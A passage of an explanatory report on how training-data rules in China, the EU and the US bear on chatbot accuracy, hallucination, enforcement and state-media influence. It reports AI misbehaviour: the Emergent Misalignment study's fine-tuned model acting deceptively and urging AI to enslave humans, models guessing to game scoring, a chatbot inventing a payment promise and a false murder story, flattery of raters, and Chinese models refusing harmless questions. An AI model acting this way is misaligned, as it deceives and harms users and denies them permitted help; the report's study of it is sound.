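|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 61 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 42 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 34 | 20 |

The check reduced wrong answers by a third for Claude Opus 4.5 and by about two thirds for the other three models, without any change to their training data. But it also reduced correct answers, so a company that competes on accuracy has a reason not to use it. When the researchers stated a penalty of three or nine points per error, the models abstained more often. Without the check, they still scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

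The same problem can arise in regulation. If a US agency sets an accuracy threshold for a chatbot and counts only correct answers, it rewards vendors whose models guess. The agency could avoid this by subtracting points for wrong answers. China's standard allows a model to refuse at most 5% of the questions in one of its test banks. If an assessor counts "I don't know" as a refusal, this limit also encourages guessing.

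Users may also encourage models to guess. The Live Science article *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* argues that people would quickly abandon a chatbot that said "I don't know" to 30% of their queries. The raters whose judgements developers use in fine-tuning also tend to prefer answers that agree with them. A developer could therefore start with accurate training data and still end up with a model that agrees with its users' mistakes.

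It is hard to say how much of the problem comes from these incentives. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and the reward for guessing as causes, but don't separate them empirically. Better incentives would not fill the gaps in a model's knowledge. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* says that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions are unanswerable.

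### Facts that go out of date

The proof assumes an unchanging world, and Kalai and Vempala treat outdated data as a separate cause of hallucinations. Suppose the town in the earlier example published a correct population figure every January from 2015 to 2026. The corpus then contains twelve accurate figures, but eleven are probably wrong answers to "How many people live there now?"

Attaching dates to the pages in the training data helps, but the data still ends on a particular day. If a developer stops collecting data in June and a town elects a new mayor in October, the model's answer about who is mayor will be wrong in December even though its training data was accurate. A web search can fix this if the chatbot finds a current page. If it doesn't, a model that has learned to guess may still name the old mayor.

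### Learning truth from mixed data

False statements are concentrated in some parts of the web. A forum that denies one massacre will often deny others, and its posts may share a tone and vocabulary. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) proposes that models use such patterns to group similar sources into "personas", some more truthful than others. Before a model wrote an answer, the researchers could predict from its internal activity whether the answer would be truthful. Fine-tuning it on true answers about some topics also made it more truthful about others. A model trained on artificial arithmetic data could carry truthfulness over to new problems only if the reliable sources in that data had enough in common.

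Later work suggests that labeling the source of training text can help. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), Gao and colleagues put each page's web address in front of its text for most of training. The model then did better on general-knowledge questions when the prompt began with an invented address that sounded like a quiz site's. Allen-Zhu and Li had found in 2024 that adding domain names let models store more knowledge, because the models learned which sites were rich in facts. A developer could therefore keep the forum post and label its source to reduce the risk that the model repeats the denial as fact.

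This only works if unreliable text is recognisable. A well-written page can give a wrong boiling point with no sign of the error in its style, and an attacker can imitate a medical journal. Rewriting a whole corpus in one polished style, as Elon Musk proposed for Grok, could also remove the cues that distinguish careful sources from careless ones.

Bad text may even make a model easier to correct. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small models with one billion parameters on about 20 billion tokens of clean web text. They added text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts, raising its share in steps from 0% to 25%. More 4chan text made the base models more toxic but also gave them a clearer internal representation of toxicity, which the researchers used to steer them away from toxic language as they generated text. With a moderate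 amount of 4chan text, the steered models were less toxic than steered models trained only on clean text, though the benefit shrank when the share became too large.

The experiment concerned toxicity, which is usually evident from a text's wording, whereas falsehood often isn't. It also involved small models and particular correction methods. Still, it is a reasonable argument against assuming that every bad document makes the finished model worse. Kalai and colleagues similarly note that base models can repeat errors from their training data, but later training reduces some of these errors, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

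### What filtering removes

Filtering bad text can also remove useful knowledge. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports on models trained on versions of the Pile, an open text collection, filtered for toxicity in different ways. With a filter that kept 90.8% of the data, the score for generating toxic text fell by 18.1, while the score for recognising it fell by 1.0. A developer might well accept that small loss in recognition.

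The 2025 paper *Deep Ignorance* provides stronger evidence that filtering works. O'Brien and colleagues removed documents about dangerous biology before training models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models learned little about the subject, and their general abilities hardly changed. Further training on 300 million tokens of related text did not fully restore the knowledge. But the models could still use dangerous information included in the prompt.

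Removing a whole subject is much easier than removing only the false statements about it. A biology filter can delete harmless pages and still serve its purpose. But if a filter against false claims about vaccines also deletes the pages that rebut them, the model learns less about vaccines and has less information for correcting false claims that still reach it through users or web searches.

### Bad examples in fine-tuning

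A few thousand bad examples can do far more damage in fine-tuning than they probably would in a web crawl. In their 2025 paper *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. When asked about unrelated subjects, the model then gave harmful advice, acted deceptively and said that AI should enslave humans. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, and the original model never did.

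Fine-tuning on the same insecure code did not have this effect when the user in the examples requested it for a computer security class. A checker who looked only at the correctness of the code would have rated the two data sets equally bad.

Later studies found that false advice can have the same effect. Turner, Soligo and colleagues fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. Up to 40% of the models' answers to unrelated questions were then harmful or hostile. OpenAI researchers produced similar behaviour by training models on incorrect answers in a single field, such as health or car maintenance, and reversed it with a few hundred good examples.

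These results are a strong reason to check fine-tuning data. The tests were extreme, since nearly all the examples in the main experiments were bad, and an ordinary data set with a 3% error rate would probably not have such effects. But China's rule that annotators must redo a batch containing inaccurate content applies at the stage where mistakes can do the most harm.

### How often current models guess

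Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* measures how often models give a wrong answer when they should admit that they don't know. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't correct, including partial answers and refusals. In autumn 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4% and Gemini 4 Carbon 11%. The firm reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in October and 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November, both at maximum effort.

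A low hallucination rate doesn't mean that a model knows more. In September, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in MiniCPM5-1B, a model with only about one billion parameters. The test's net score, which subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, is more informative. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48. These scores and the two models' hallucination rates imply that Carbon answered about 59% of all questions correctly and 5% wrongly, while Opus answered about 65% correctly and 17% wrongly.

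False text in the training data is unlikely to explain most of this range, because large developers all draw heavily on the public web and their corpora are unlikely to differ that much in accuracy. Differences in how developers train models to handle uncertainty are a more plausible explanation, especially since changing only the answering procedure greatly reduced wrong answers in the SimpleQA experiment.

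The comparison can't prove this, because the models also differ in size, training data and how much they reason before answering. Each rate also covers a different set of questions, since it leaves out those the model answered correctly, and a model that answers more questions correctly may be left with harder ones. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) also notes that some wrong answers are not guesses but familiar human misconceptions that the model repeats. Bad data could well cause those errors. To isolate the effect of the corpus, a developer would have to train the same model twice, once on ordinary web text and once on the same text with the false statements removed, and then fine-tune both in the same way.

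## How are these rules enforced in practice?

No authority in China or the European Union seems to have penalised a developer for untrue training data. Regulators usually can't tell whether false training data caused a chatbot's wrong answer. Partly for that reason, they have concentrated on what is easier to prove, such as whether a company registered its service, kept records or published prohibited content.

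### Getting a chatbot approved in China

Suppose a company in Guangzhou has trained its own model and wants to offer it to the public as a homework helper. The company first tests itself against GB/T 45654, the State Administration for Market Regulation's standard, which sets the sample sizes and pass marks. Officials and outside assessors also use it as a reference.

The company can get help with the tests. A laboratory for generative AI safety that opened in Guangdong province in September 2025 has built a test system with about a million questions. According to *广东：已备案195款大模型，位居全国前列* (2026), a report by the Guangdong news service 南方+, the system covers companies' self-assessments, the official checks at filing and inspections after launch.

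Next, a provider files its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national regulator, and its generative AI service with the provincial office (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026, in *Cybersecurity 2026*). If the application succeeds, the CAC puts the service on a public list. The company must then display the model's name and filing number in its product. If it had built the homework helper on another company's filed model through a software connection (an API), it would only have to register with the local office.

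By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed filing and 955 applications had registered, according to the CAC's notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The totals at the end of 2025 were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The CAC accepted 497 services in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 446 in all of 2025. In July, it listed services from seven phone makers, including Apple and Samsung, so foreign companies can pass too.

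The CAC's notice doesn't include the number of applications that failed or that companies withdrew, so outsiders can't calculate a refusal rate or find out whether any company failed because of its training data.

At filing, officials seem mostly to question the model and read what the company submits. The Guangdong system consists of questions, and 南方+ mentions no equivalent tool for examining a corpus. The cost of examining the data doesn't fully explain this. In September and October 2026, 133 services completed filing. Repeating the standard's manual check of 4,000 items for each one, at two minutes per item, would occupy about 50 people full-time. Checking whether the statements in those items were true would take roughly 50 times as much work, or more than 2,500 people. China could easily afford the first check and could probably staff the second, but officials would also need access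 to data that companies prefer to keep secret.

If the same questions are used for practice and for the official test, a company could train its model on the expected answers. A large question set reduces this risk when the company has seen only a small part of it. If the company had seen 10,000 of the million questions, it would recognize only about 10 of 1,000 randomly drawn test questions. But if it had access to the whole set, it could prepare for every question.

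### What the campaigns removed

The CAC also runs yearly campaigns against misuse of the internet. In April 2025 it began a three-month campaign on AI. One target was the use of information that infringes intellectual property or privacy (Wininger, *China Launches Special Campaign*). By June, regulators had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products (CGTN, *China tackles over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April*, 2025). In Shanghai, the targets included unregistered services, unauthorised voice cloning and tools that undress people in pictures (TechNode, *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms*, 2025).

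The 2026 campaign addressed training data more directly. The plans the CAC announced on 30 April included examining large models' registration, safety reviews and training data sets, according to Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026). *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the law firm 植德律师事务所, reports that in the first phase officials dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps and AI agents and over 26,000 accounts, deleted more than six million items of content, and took down nine open-source data sets.

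Removing those nine data sets is the most direct action against training data in any of these cases. Neither the digest nor 王 (2026), in *Chinas Internetaufsicht zieht Bilanz der KI-Kampagne*, names them or says which rules they broke. They may have contained pornography, personal details or political material, so it would be a guess to say they were removed for inaccuracy. Removing a data set also doesn't change models already trained on it.

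Officials in Zhejiang province ordered companies to correct problems with training data safety and data poisoning. DeepSeek added software that looks for anomalies during data collection and preparation. 王 describes this as protection against manipulation. Such software might flag 250 pages that all contain the same odd phrase, but an outdated population figure would not stand out as an anomaly.

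In the second phase, regulators removed another 5.61 million items and acted against 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). The CAC said the companies behind the chatbots Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie Bot had tightened their review of "training and output content". It did not say what the reviewers look for.

The CAC published a further set of enforcement cases on 15 September. *Key Takeaways from the CAC's Latest Enforcement Cases* (HexCode, 2026) lists subjects such as weak passwords, data leaks, missing labels on AI-generated content and security assessments, but not inaccurate training data.

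Chinese authorities act much more directly against false statements spread by a person than against those in training data. In the first half of 2026, police investigated over 170 cases in which people had used AI to produce online rumours, and took action against more than 190 individuals (Xinhua's *China intensifies fight against AI-enabled crimes* (2026)). In these cases police have a specific statement and a person who posted it, whereas a false sentence in a corpus may have an unknown author and no visible effect.

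### What the police found in 2026

Police also inspect the companies. During 2026, the cybersecurity bureau of the Ministry of Public Security had local police examine AI models and services that had already filed or registered. It published its findings on 6 December. More than 60% of the companies had problems with how they obtained, labeled or used training data, according to *China's Police Found Training-Data Problems at Over 60% of the AI Firms* (Faisal, 2026). The bureau did not disclose how many companies had been inspected, and it announced no penalties.

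The police found faults in how companies manage data, but it is unclear whether they checked any facts in the data. For example, one leading developer had left the vetting and training of its outsourced labelers entirely to suppliers. The police criticised this poor supervision, which could easily lead to wrong labels, but reported nothing about the labels themselves.

每日经济新闻's *公安部网安局：生成式人工智能安全，需要我们共同维护* (2026) reports the bureau's criticism that most operators still focus their protective effort on making the model "say fewer wrong things", and lack verifiable control over its output and over how data moves and who uses it. The Chinese phrase can cover anything a model is not supposed to say, including things that are true. Companies have good reason to prioritize this if officials decide on their applications largely by asking the model questions.

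The bureau told companies to keep records that show inspectors where data came from and what it was for. If a company can't prove that it followed its own written procedures, inspectors may treat those procedures as evidence of bad management. The bureau also stressed that filing is a condition of entry and doesn't prove safety. A company that builds a public service on someone else's filed model must itself register and undergo a safety assessment.

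Better records would help with accuracy only indirectly. An inspector can learn from a log that a page came from a town's website in 2015, but not whether the town counted its residents correctly. Knowing the source and date does let the inspector check the population figure, which is nearly impossible with text of unknown origin.

In its introduction to the State Administration for Market Regulation's standard, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology doubts that the stricter requirements can be enforced while Chinese AI companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so quickly. The police findings lend some support to this doubt, since most of the companies inspected had problems with their data even though they had passed the entry procedure.

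### False answers in Chinese courts

A court in Hangzhou has considered what a provider owes a user who receives a false answer. In June 2025, someone asked a chatbot about university admissions and got wrong information about a campus. When the user objected, the chatbot's reply repeated the error and included a promise to pay 100,000 yuan if the information proved wrong, along with a suggestion to sue at the Hangzhou Internet Court. The user sued there for 9,999 yuan.

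The court dismissed the claim. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026) dates the ruling to December 2025, while Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG places it in January 2026 and notes that neither side appealed. According to Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors*, the court treated the chatbot's answers as a service, not a product, so the developer was not automatically responsible for a defect and the user had to show both fault and harm. The chatbot's promise did not bind the company, because a program cannot make a legal commitment.

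The court found that the company was not at fault because it had taken reasonable care. It had used the accuracy measures common in the industry and had warned users that answers might be wrong. The court applied an effort standard, like the one in the Interim Measures, and judged the company against common industry practice. If every large developer trains on unchecked web pages, a company that does the same can hardly be called careless under this standard. The standard could become stricter as the usual measures improve.

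In another Hangzhou case, by contrast, the court ruled against two companies whose AI writing tools produced fake recommendations for a social media platform. It ordered them to stop the service and pay 100,000 yuan in damages for unfair competition, according to the OECD's *China's First AI-Generated Fake Review Case Ruled* (2026). The tools produced false content in ordinary use, so the court did not need to examine how the models had been trained.

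### Accuracy complaints in Europe

The AI Act's data duties for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so European authorities cannot enforce them yet. The GDPR's accuracy principle already applies, and several people have cited it in complaints about ChatGPT. In Poland, the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik complained about biographical details that the chatbot had invented.

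In April 2024, noyb, a privacy organisation based in Vienna, filed a complaint in Austria on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. OpenAI had told him that it could block answers about him but could not correct the date. If the training data rarely or never included the date, cleaning that data would not have helped him.

noyb's second complaint concerned a much more harmful error. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen from Trondheim in Norway, asked ChatGPT who he was. Fortune (2025) reports that the chatbot described him as a convicted murderer who had killed two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, and had tried to kill the third. The complaint, noyb (2025), quotes the answer, which added a 21-year prison sentence and remarks on how the case had shocked the nation. The whole story was false. noyb took the case to Norway's data protection authority in March 2025.

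No authority seems to have published a decision on either of noyb's complaints. A ruling would be valuable because the complaints concern birth dates and criminal convictions, which are matters of record, so the accuracy principle should apply to them if it applies to chatbots at all.

### The Italian fine

The one large European penalty against OpenAI had little to do with accuracy. Italy's data protection authority temporarily banned ChatGPT in March 2023, and on 2 November 2024 it fined the company €15 million and ordered a six-month public information campaign. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) lists the alleged breaches, none of which concerns false answers: using personal data in training without a legal basis, explaining its practices poorly, failing to report a data leak, not checking users' ages, and not running an earlier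 campaign that the authority had ordered.

The Court of Rome annulled the whole order on 18 March 2026 without examining any of those allegations. Under the GDPR, a company with a base in the EU answers mainly to the data protection authority of the country where that base is for its cross-border processing. OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary in March 2023, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission recognised it as the company's European base on 15 February 2024. Italy had not issued its final decision by then, so the court held that Italy should have handed the case to Ireland.

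The allegations against OpenAI remain unresolved. According to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026), other national authorities had already passed their files on OpenAI to the Irish regulator, and the ruling set no timetable for what happens there. Only 1.3% of GDPR cases across Europe led to a fine between 2018 and 2023.

Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) calls the Italian order the only final enforcement decision in Europe about the period when ChatGPT was launched, but notes that authorities have changed companies' behaviour without fines. Within weeks of the 2023 ban, OpenAI published a privacy notice, let people opt out of having their data used for training, and introduced age checks. In 2024 the Irish authority persuaded Meta to postpone training on Europeans' public posts for nearly a year.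 After the authority went to court, X agreed to stop using such posts to train Grok.

These interventions show that a regulator can keep data out of a model. They all concerned whether a company was allowed to use the data, so regulators would have treated an accurate post the same as a false one. Canadian regulators took a similar approach in May 2026, when they found that OpenAI had collected personal data for ChatGPT without valid consent.

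### Removing a false statement from a model

OpenAI can't correct a single statement in a model's parameters as an editor could in a newspaper's archive. Deleting a web page and retraining the model would help only if some page had told the story about Holmen, which may not have existed anywhere until the model generated it. Developers therefore use other remedies, each of which leaves part of the problem in place:

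- They can block every answer that contains the name. This reliably stops the false story but also suppresses true information.
- They can filter answers that combine the name with words like "murder". Such a filter leaves harmless answers alone but may miss the same accusation in other words.
- They can have the chatbot search the web before answering. This works well for people with a public record, but for a private citizen the search may find nothing, and the model must then admit it.
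- They can fine-tune the model to say that it doesn't know who an obscure person is. This could protect many people at once, though the model will sometimes refuse to answer about people it does know.

When Neowin's *ChatGPT labels Norwegian man a child murderer, sparking complaint from Noyb* repeated the question, ChatGPT no longer produced the false murder story. It listed a few business owners with similar names, with a caveat that they might not be the same person. noyb objected that the false data might still be in the model. This is hard to test because outsiders can't look up a sentence in the model's parameters. Even if the model could still produce the story under unusual conditions, it is debatable whether that counts as storing it.

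Repeating the question is also weaker evidence than it appears, because models choose their words partly at random. If ChatGPT still told the story once in every 50 attempts, an investigator who asked ten times would have about an 82% chance of never seeing it. To be 95% sure that the rate was below 2%, the investigator would need about 150 answers in a row without the story. The result would hold only for that wording and that version of the model.

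### Demands and lawsuits in the United States

Outsiders cannot easily see how agencies enforce the American purchasing rules. If a model gives a slanted answer, the agency and the vendor first try to fix the problem under their contract. The government does not publish its evaluations of contractors' performance, so a vendor could correct a model without the public hearing of it.

State officials have acted more openly. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, sent demand letters to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta. He objected that their chatbots had placed Donald Trump last when asked to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism (JTA's *After AI chatbots rank Trump low on antisemitism*). He asked whether the companies had trained their chatbots to distort historical facts while advertising them as neutral (the Missouri Attorney General's *Attorney General Bailey Fights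 To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*). He threatened to pursue them for deceptive business practices.

The legal theory resembles the one the FTC proposed a year later, and would be a reasonable basis for action against a company that had secretly trained its model to disparage a politician. But Bailey's only evidence was the answers to a single prompt, which can't show what the developers intended. A ranking of presidents also depends on how one weighs their words, policies and associates, so "factually inaccurate" is a poor description of an answer he disliked. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* interprets the letters as a complaint that companies don't censor their models enough when the subject is Trump.

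Kazaryan and Haek, writing for the think tank The Future of Free Speech, object that the letters are "jawboning", the use of informal government pressure to influence speech. They point out that Bailey's name headed a 2023 complaint accusing the Biden administration of doing this to social media companies. A demand letter can influence speech without any ruling, because a company may find it easier to change how its chatbot answers questions about presidents than to explain its training methods to a state prosecutor.

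People have also sued over false statements that AI systems made about them. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), the radio host Mark Walters sued because ChatGPT had falsely said he was accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the journalist who received the answer had not believed it and had seen warnings about errors, and partly because Walters had not shown that the company was at fault. The Hangzhou court reasoned similarly about fault. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta because its AI had falsely linked him to the 2021 attack on the US Capitol. Meta settled in August 2025 and took him on as an adviser on political bias.

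### What regulators can observe

Regulators in all these cases worked from company records, samples of data, or the model's answers. The table shows how much they can establish from each.

| Evidence | What a regulator can establish | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Company records | Where data came from, who labeled it, whether the company followed its procedures | Whether the data is true, or whether undocumented data went in |
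| A random sample of the data | The approximate share of items with a given fault | Rare items, and where the other faulty items are |
| Answers to test questions | How often the model fails on those questions | Why it fails, and how it answers questions outside the test |
| A complaint about one answer | That the model made a particular false statement | How often it does so, and whether training data caused it |

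The Chinese and European methods miss different errors. China's test questions can show fairly well how a chatbot handles common or forbidden subjects, but even in a bank of a million, nobody would think to include one about a private citizen in Trondheim. Holmen found that error himself because he was the person most likely to ask. Europe's complaint system can catch such errors, but only after the chatbot has made them and only if the victim hears about them, and employers or neighbours who ask the same question may never mention the answer.

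With better access to training data, investigators could easily find some of what is now hidden. Olmo 3's training data is public, so an investigator could search it for Holmen's name and learn whether any page tells the story. For ChatGPT, only OpenAI can run that search. Under the GDPR, data protection authorities can demand the information they need for an investigation, and searching for one name would take far less work than auditing a corpus. If the search found a false page, the authority could order its deletion before the next training run. If it found nothing, the authority would know that the error had to come from the way the model handles people about whom it has little data.

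## Do the rules change the values and opinions that models express?

Chinese models refuse political questions far more often than models built elsewhere, probably in large part because of Chinese law. American models don't seem to have moved in any consistent direction since the 2025 executive order on "woke AI". The best experimental evidence is about government control of the press, which can influence even models that the government doesn't regulate.

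A state can shape models by regulating their developers, as China does when it requires data to respect the core socialist values. Such rules mainly affect models offered within the state's borders. A state can also set conditions for the models it buys, as the US government does, which affects companies that want the contracts. Finally, it can control the media whose pages developers collect, which can affect any model that learns from text in the country's language, wherever its developer is.

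### State media in the training data

The most comprehensive study of media control is *State media control influences large language models* by Waight, Yang and colleagues (*Nature*, May 2026). It combines six studies, only some of which can show cause and effect.

| What the researchers tested | Size | Main result | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does an open corpus contain state-coordinated text? | 189 million Chinese documents | 1.64% match such text | Descriptive |
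| Have commercial models memorised it? | 1,000 phrases, five models | Models completed 3% to almost 10% of the phrases | Descriptive |
| Does extra training on it change answers? | Up to 64,000 documents, 144 prompts | Nearly 80% of answers became more favourable to China's government | Causal, for a small open model |
| Do Chinese prompts bring more favourable answers than English ones? | 70 prompts on China, nine human judges | Judges chose the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time | Causal for the prompt's language, not for state media |
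| Does this also happen with real users' questions? | 952 prompts | Same direction in all four models | Causal for the prompt's language, not for state media |
| Does the pattern follow press freedom? | 37 countries, 4,941 prompts | Answers were more favourable where the press is less free | Correlational |

For the first study, the researchers collected text that the Chinese state had written or selected, including about 530,000 newspaper articles based on government scripts and about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They compared this text with the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open corpus drawn from Common Crawl, and counted a match when two documents shared many five-word sequences. CulturaX contained about 41 times as many matching documents as documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders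 or institutions, between 3% and 24% matched, depending on the keyword.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. Most of the rest were pages on other sites that shared passages with the official text. A developer who blocked every official outlet would leave nearly nine tenths of the matching documents in the corpus.

In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) counted pages by website instead and found that state outlets host only 0.2% of the Chinese pages in FineWeb-2, a multilingual web corpus. The two results agree quite well, since 12% of 1.64% is also about 0.2%, although the corpora and the lists of sites differ.

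Among English pages, the same researchers divided state media into controlled outlets, such as Russia's RT, and editorially independent ones, such as the BBC. The controlled outlets' share of state-media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025, mostly because independent outlets fell from about 0.22% of all English pages to about 0.01%. Controlled outlets rose only from about 0.14% to about 0.18%, and state media as a whole shrank from 0.36% to 0.19%.

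The latest part of this shift began in late 2024, and Li and colleagues attribute it to independent publishers blocking crawlers. Laws that let publishers withhold their text, such as the copyright rules developers must respect under the EU's AI Act, may leave a corpus with less independent news. The percentages also depend on which outlets count as controlled. The US government's own foreign broadcasters, including Voice of America, became part of that category in the study's database in 2025. Under the database's 2022 ratings, the percentage rose from 33% to 82%.

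State media supply a much larger share of pages in languages with little text online, including 17.8% in Uyghur, 7.8% in Belarusian and 7.7% in Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian. Controlled outlets account for nearly three fifths of the state media pages in both Uyghur and Belarusian, while all of those in Nynorsk come from independent broadcasters.

### From training text to answers

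Waight and colleagues tested whether commercial models had learned from state-coordinated text by giving them the first ten words of twenty-word phrases typical of it. The models completed these phrases at least as often as they completed phrases typical of other Chinese web pages. They were very probably trained on state-coordinated text, though this alone doesn't show that it changed the opinions they express.

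In the pre-training experiment, the researchers used the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open Meta model that had seen very little Chinese. They continued pre-training separate copies on scripted news, on other state-controlled news about similar topics, and on ordinary Chinese web pages, then gave every copy the same fine-tuning in English. After only 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers to Chinese prompts were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change.

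The other two kinds of text also moved the model in this direction, but less. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the version trained on 64,000 ordinary web pages both answered yes. The version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country.

Only the added text differed between the versions, so the experiment shows cause and effect. But the size of the effect may be different in commercial models. Llama 2 was trained on the scripted articles last, and models tend to be influenced most by text from late in training. A commercial developer mixes such articles into trillions of tokens of other text.

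The effect was strongest in Chinese and weaker in languages that share fewer tokens with it. Waight and colleagues therefore looked for the same pattern in commercial models by asking each question in both Chinese and English. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers without knowing which prompt had produced each one. On subjects other than China, they chose the answer to the Chinese prompt 52.8% of the time, which is close to chance. A larger test used a model as the judge. On questions about China, it chose the answer to the Chinese prompt 68.8% of the time for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. The more capable model from each company showed the larger difference.

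In these audits, the language of a question changes the answer, but state media may not be the reason. People writing in Chinese may be warmer about China than foreigners writing in English, even if they have never copied a government script. The smaller shift that ordinary web pages produced in Llama 2 is consistent with this explanation.

The comparison of 37 countries has a similar weakness, because countries with a controlled press differ from others in many ways. It covers countries where at least 70% of the official language's speakers live, so each language's web text mostly reflects one country's media. The pattern did not appear for questions about the United States or China, which rules out the explanation that some languages just produce more positive answers. The pattern also largely held when the researchers used Spanish or Chinese instead of English for comparison. They reran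 the memorisation test and both kinds of audit on newer models before publication and report that the results held.

Cleaner training data would not entirely remove the influence of state media, because chatbots also search the web. Li and colleagues gave models articles from a country's state media to consult before answering questions about territorial disputes. The answers moved towards that country's claims, most strongly when the articles were in English and aimed at foreigners.

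### How Chinese models answer political questions

Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, usually 100 times each. They took the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked, and events censored on Chinese social media. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The five American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time.

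The results for accuracy are less clear-cut. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the GPT models. But the rates for BaiChuan and ChatGLM were about 8%, within the GPT models' range. Some of the wrong answers disputed the question, and others left out the main point, such as one that described internet censorship as managing the internet "in accordance with the law". One model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

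The gap between Chinese and other models was much smaller on the 30 less sensitive questions, which is good evidence that the Chinese models did not simply perform worse overall. They can still refuse harmless questions, though. DeepSeek declined to give Pan and Xu travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because a nearby inscription praises Mao Zedong.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's standards institute NIST, has compared DeepSeek's models with American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025) reports that three DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models. The test used 190 open questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek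 Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

NIST's later *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* found that the model, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English. The Chinese-language figure was about the same as for DeepSeek's R1-0528, until then the most censored Chinese model that CAISI had tested.

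Newer models show the same tendency, but to very different degrees. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) measures how often models comply with requests involving political claims. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of benign requests but 18% of those critical of China, although the critical claims appear in mainstream Western reporting. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), all six Chinese models failed a ten-question test on Taiwan's sovereignty. Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek R1 scored zero in both languages, while MiniMax M2 passed five questions in Chinese and six in English. Any such test has to treat one side's position in a territorial dispute as correct, so the scores are a better measure of agreement with Beijing than of accuracy.

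The slant can also affect answers about subjects outside China. When asked about the killings in the Ukrainian town of Bucha, DeepSeek vaguely acknowledged international concern and added, unprompted, that "China has consistently supported peace and dialogue," according to an Estonian report summarised by CEPA.

### Training data, fine-tuning or a filter?

A refusal could come from gaps in the pre-training data, from fine-tuning, or from a filter on the company's service. A filter is the easiest to identify, because anyone can run an open model without the company's service and compare the answers.

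*Guided Intelligence*, a study by Colville, Yang and colleagues funded by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, compared two versions of Kimi K2 Thinking. The copy on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, followed the Chinese government's line on Taiwan's democracy, religious freedom and human rights in Xinjiang. Moonshot's own international chatbot, which can search the web, gave balanced answers to some of these questions and cited groups such as Human Rights Watch. On others, it started to answer from international sources, then stopped and displayed a refusal. The official line in the downloaded copy must therefore come from its training, while the chatbot's interrupted answers suggest that a filter blocked them.

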